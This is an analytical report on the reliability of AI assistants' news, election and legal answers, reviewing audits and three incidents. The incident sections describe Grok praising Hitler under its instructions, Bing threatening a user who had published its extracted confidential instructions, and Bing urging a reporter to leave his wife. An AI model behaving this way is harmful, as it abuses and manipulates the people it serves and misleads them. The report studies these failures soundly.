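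The study's follow-up questions help separate misreporting from other errors. Of the 464 answers with significant factual errors, 288 (62%) inaccurately reproduced the broadcaster's own content while citing it. For example, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, including invented wording.

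The study gives examples of assistants repeating errors from false or outdated pages, but it doesn't count them. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article may have been right when the BBC published it, so Copilot's mistake was choosing it and ignoring its date. In one answer to a Dutch broadcaster, Copilot said both that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April.

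When an assistant presents an opinion as fact, its source may be sound and its only error may be failing to say whose opinion it is. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, a view from an interview with a Czech politician. It also presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as undisputed, although several economists had disputed it.

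The study defines editorialising as adding a judgment that the cited source does not contain. ChatGPT attributed to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF the claim that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods, but RTBF had used neither word. Such words may come from the model's training or from another page it read, and the ratings can't show which.

Some answers took their tone from their sources. When asked where the 2026 World Cup would take place, Copilot relied entirely on pages from FIFA, football's governing body, and called the tournament a "historic event for global football". When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini answered by quoting a lewd joke from a satirical Radio France programme, without mentioning that it was satire. The laboratory tests on sarcasm scored only factual answers, so they would not have detected this effect on tone.

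The 45% figure is less precise than the sample size suggests. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40%. The assistants may work better in some languages, and some journalists may have been stricter than others. Project teams rechecked every significant problem that a journalist had flagged, which can remove false alarms but can't find errors the journalist missed. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

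The BBC's own figures suggest some improvement. In the first round, from December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% six months later. Opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the rounds had 362 and 237 answers, so that fall could be chance. The rounds are also harder to compare because they used different products and questions. The first used paid versions of three assistants and probably included more developing stories.

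*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results. In July 2026, the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures to argue for regulation (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

### Finding the article behind a quotation

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested only the citations of eight AI search tools, and reported the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers gave the tools 200 excerpts from news articles by 20 publishers and asked them to identify each article and its publisher. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article within the first three results.

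The AI search tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Futurism reports error rates of 37% for Perplexity, the most accurate tool, and 94% for Grok 3. Nolan (2025) points out in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that the tools also rarely admitted uncertainty.

All these errors concern where a text came from. The test included no false articles that the tools could repeat and no open questions where they could add opinion. The 60% error rate is also a poor estimate of how often ordinary search answers are wrong, because few people paste in a paragraph to find its publisher.

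In a smaller test with a more ordinary request, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and the summary matched the article in only 142 of those cases. The other summaries were inaccurate, partly accurate or plagiarised. In one summary, ChatGPT added that an incident had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas". The article mentioned no debate, and Roy knew of none. Roy appears to have been the only rater, so there is no measure of agreement between raters.

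### False claims that circulate online

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. It sells its ratings and its database of false claims, including to AI companies, so it benefits when chatbots do badly. For each claim in the database, its testers write three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request for help spreading it. With ten claims, each chatbot gets 30 prompts.

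*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, according to the EBU, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to web search. The share they answered without repeating the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both shares rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, a much smaller increase than the title suggests.

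False-claim rates for individual chatbots are rough because each is based on few answers. The Decoder reports rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, a difference of two answers out of 30. In January 2026, the average for eleven chatbots was still above 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

These audits measure repeated falsehoods, but a chatbot can take a falsehood from a web page, from memory or from the question. In one test, NewsGuard asked whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim from a Russian influence operation. This question, like the leading one about Millbrook Pool, may steer the search towards pages that repeat the claim.

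The results also depend on the claims tested and the product. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and many people see these without choosing to use a chatbot.

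A case from the 2026 US midterm elections gives better evidence about the role of sources, because the web changed while the question stayed much the same. In late October, a video that was probably altered with AI accused a Texas Senate candidate of sexual misconduct. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot at first repeated the false accusation, but later cited fact-checkers, who had by then widely debunked it. Microsoft said reliable information was lacking at first. The change fits that explanation, though the companies could also have adjusted their products.

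Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles correcting them. The corrections may not have appeared in the search results, or the models may have given them too little weight.

### Two error rates for the same election

Two organisations tested chatbots on election questions before the same midterms and reported very different error rates. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, put real voters' questions to seven products, including Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, tested eight models and found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers.

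Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news-agency report on Forum AI did not give the number of questions or the scoring method. The two organisations may have asked about different things, or one may have counted small mistakes that the other ignored, so averaging their figures would make no sense.

IFPG's figures also vary by type of question. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. On these questions, Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that an internal comparison with the web version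 had produced similar results.

The published results do not report an accuracy rate for Google's search summaries separately from the other products. They also do not distinguish between a wrong deadline copied from an old page and one that the model misread or invented.

An earlier Forum AI test, from May 2026, found that chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times in 35% of answers about foreign policy. Citing RT may be appropriate when an answer attributes a Russian government position to it, so this figure doesn't measure how often the answers repeated propaganda.

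### Legal research tools

Legal research should suit grounding well, because publishers have already collected and checked the court decisions and statutes it relies on. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this in *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 preprint from Stanford and Yale. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and put them to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers, and to GPT-4 without retrieval.

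"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33% and GPT-4, which answered without retrieval, in 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations, but not enough to justify some vendors' claims that their tools avoided them.

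The study's definition covers both misreporting a source and repeating a bad one, and its examples include each. Westlaw's tool invented a provision in the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI described the legal standard for abortion restrictions using *Casey*, a real Supreme Court decision that the Court had overruled in 2022. An answer can report *Casey* accurately and still be wrong about current law, so a model can give false answers even when every ruling in its collection is genuine.

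Some of the questions contained false premises or were about points that courts disagree on, so the rates are probably higher than a lawyer would see in routine work. In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of three specialised tools and ChatGPT on about 200 legal research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers. Vals AI did not include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools, so its test can't show whether those tools have improved.

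### Causes, ordinary use and newer models

An auditor who sees only a question and an answer can rarely establish what caused an error. The assistant may not have searched. After the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about it, and one replied, "That didn't happen." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) notes that these products can look up current news but may not be optimised to do so. An answer from outdated memory looks to a user like a failure of grounding, although the model may have read no source. A citation does not prove that the answer came from the cited source, because a model can attach one to an answer it has already produced from memory.

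To find the cause, an auditor would need the passages the model read and a way to run the same question again with one of them changed. Companies seldom allow this. A system that uses only good sources helps a little, because it rules out bad sources as the cause. ChatEurope (2026), a chatbot run by European media organisations, answers only from its partners' vetted articles. The team first chose the fastest model available, but its answers left out details from the articles. A slower, more capable model did considerably better. Broad questions still tended to bring up articles from the wrong period. The team evaluated its own product and published no error rates.

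Audits also differ from ordinary use. The EBU took its questions from real searches but added an instruction to prefer a particular broadcaster. Many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better sources than usual. NewsGuard deliberately chooses false claims for its audits.

News questions do not represent most of what people ask AI systems. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey of 18,921 people in nine countries, half used generative AI at least weekly, but only 8% used it for news, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Far more people (57%) had come across AI in a search engine during the previous week. That makes search summaries more important to audit than chatbots, but the EBU left out Google's AI Overviews because they often did not appear for current news questions.

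The results also go out of date quickly. The ChatGPT answers in the EBU study came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the free default before the study appeared. An audit can establish that a product made certain errors on certain dates, but checking the current version requires a new test with the same questions and scoring.

### Grok's extremist posts, July 2025

Incidents are less reliable than audits for estimating how often a problem occurs, because people share the most shocking answers. They can reveal more about causes, since the company that runs the system sometimes investigates and explains what it found. But the company is also defending itself, and outsiders usually can't check its explanation.

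On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, published antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed a software change that had been active for 16 hours. The change had restored old instructions, and xAI said it had identified the harmful ones by experimentally removing parts of the prompt. One instruction told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. Others told it not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and to write engaging replies like a human. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

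Some of the hostility came from the posts Grok was answering, which were its source text. But according to xAI, Grok adopted their tone because its instructions told it to, so the case provides little evidence about whether a model would pick up anger from a search result without such an instruction.

Copying can't fully explain Grok's answers, either. In one exchange, a user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with a supposedly anti-white post, and Grok named Hitler. The question was leading, but Grok supplied the name. Training must have made that answer possible, and the instruction about political correctness may have made it more likely. xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause, but it published no data that would let others test this. The instructions are therefore more to blame for the tone than the source text, though both contributed.

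### AI Overviews and the edible rocks, May 2024

Google introduced AI Overviews to all users in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing summaries that recommended eating at least one small rock a day and adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place. The advice about rocks came from an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and the advice about glue came from an old joke on Reddit.

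Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in a blog post at the end of the month that AI Overviews generally did not make things up as other language models might. She said the errors usually came from misread queries, misread language on web pages or a lack of good information. Little serious material existed on how many rocks to eat, because hardly anyone had asked before the screenshots spread. A geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website, and the overview linked to that page, one of the few on the subject. After the errors, Google limited the use of satire and user-generated content and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. Some of the other screenshots in circulation were fake.

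The source text is more to blame in this incident than in the other two. The page contained the false advice, and the system repeated it. Nobody has suggested that the system's instructions or training favoured eating rocks. *The Onion* did not deceive its readers, who know that it prints jokes, but the copy on the software company's site lacked that cue. The search selected a relevant but unsuitable page, and the model took it literally. Almost any language model asked without a source would advise against eating rocks, so this was a knowledge conflict in which the model gave the page too much weight.

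Reid also reported that content-policy violations occurred on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. Policy violations are a narrower category than errors, so this figure doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong.

### Bing's hostile replies, February 2023

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and early testers soon published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. When one user correctly said that the year was 2023, the chatbot told him that he had not been a good user. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

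Some of the hostile replies involved articles about Bing itself. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he asked it about himself, it found reports of this on the web and called him a threat to its security. When users showed it an *Ars Technica* article about ways to extract those instructions, it called the article a hoax. In a conversation with an Associated Press reporter, it complained about press coverage of its mistakes, then compared the reporter to Hitler.

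These articles gave the chatbot claims to dispute, but they did not contain the insults and threats it wrote. It contradicted the *Ars Technica* report, which is the opposite of both sycophancy to context and tone transfer. Coverage of Bing also can't explain the argument about the date. Roose had steered his conversation with the chatbot towards hidden desires by asking about its "shadow self".

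Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. The company responded by limiting conversations to five turns. The user's tone is part of the input but not a source passage, and von Hagen had not been abusive when Bing threatened him. The model's training and its instructions, which gave it a persona and rules to keep secret, are therefore more plausible causes of the hostility than the text it retrieved. Microsoft published no test that repeated the conversations without the retrieved articles, so exactly how much the articles contributed remains unknown.
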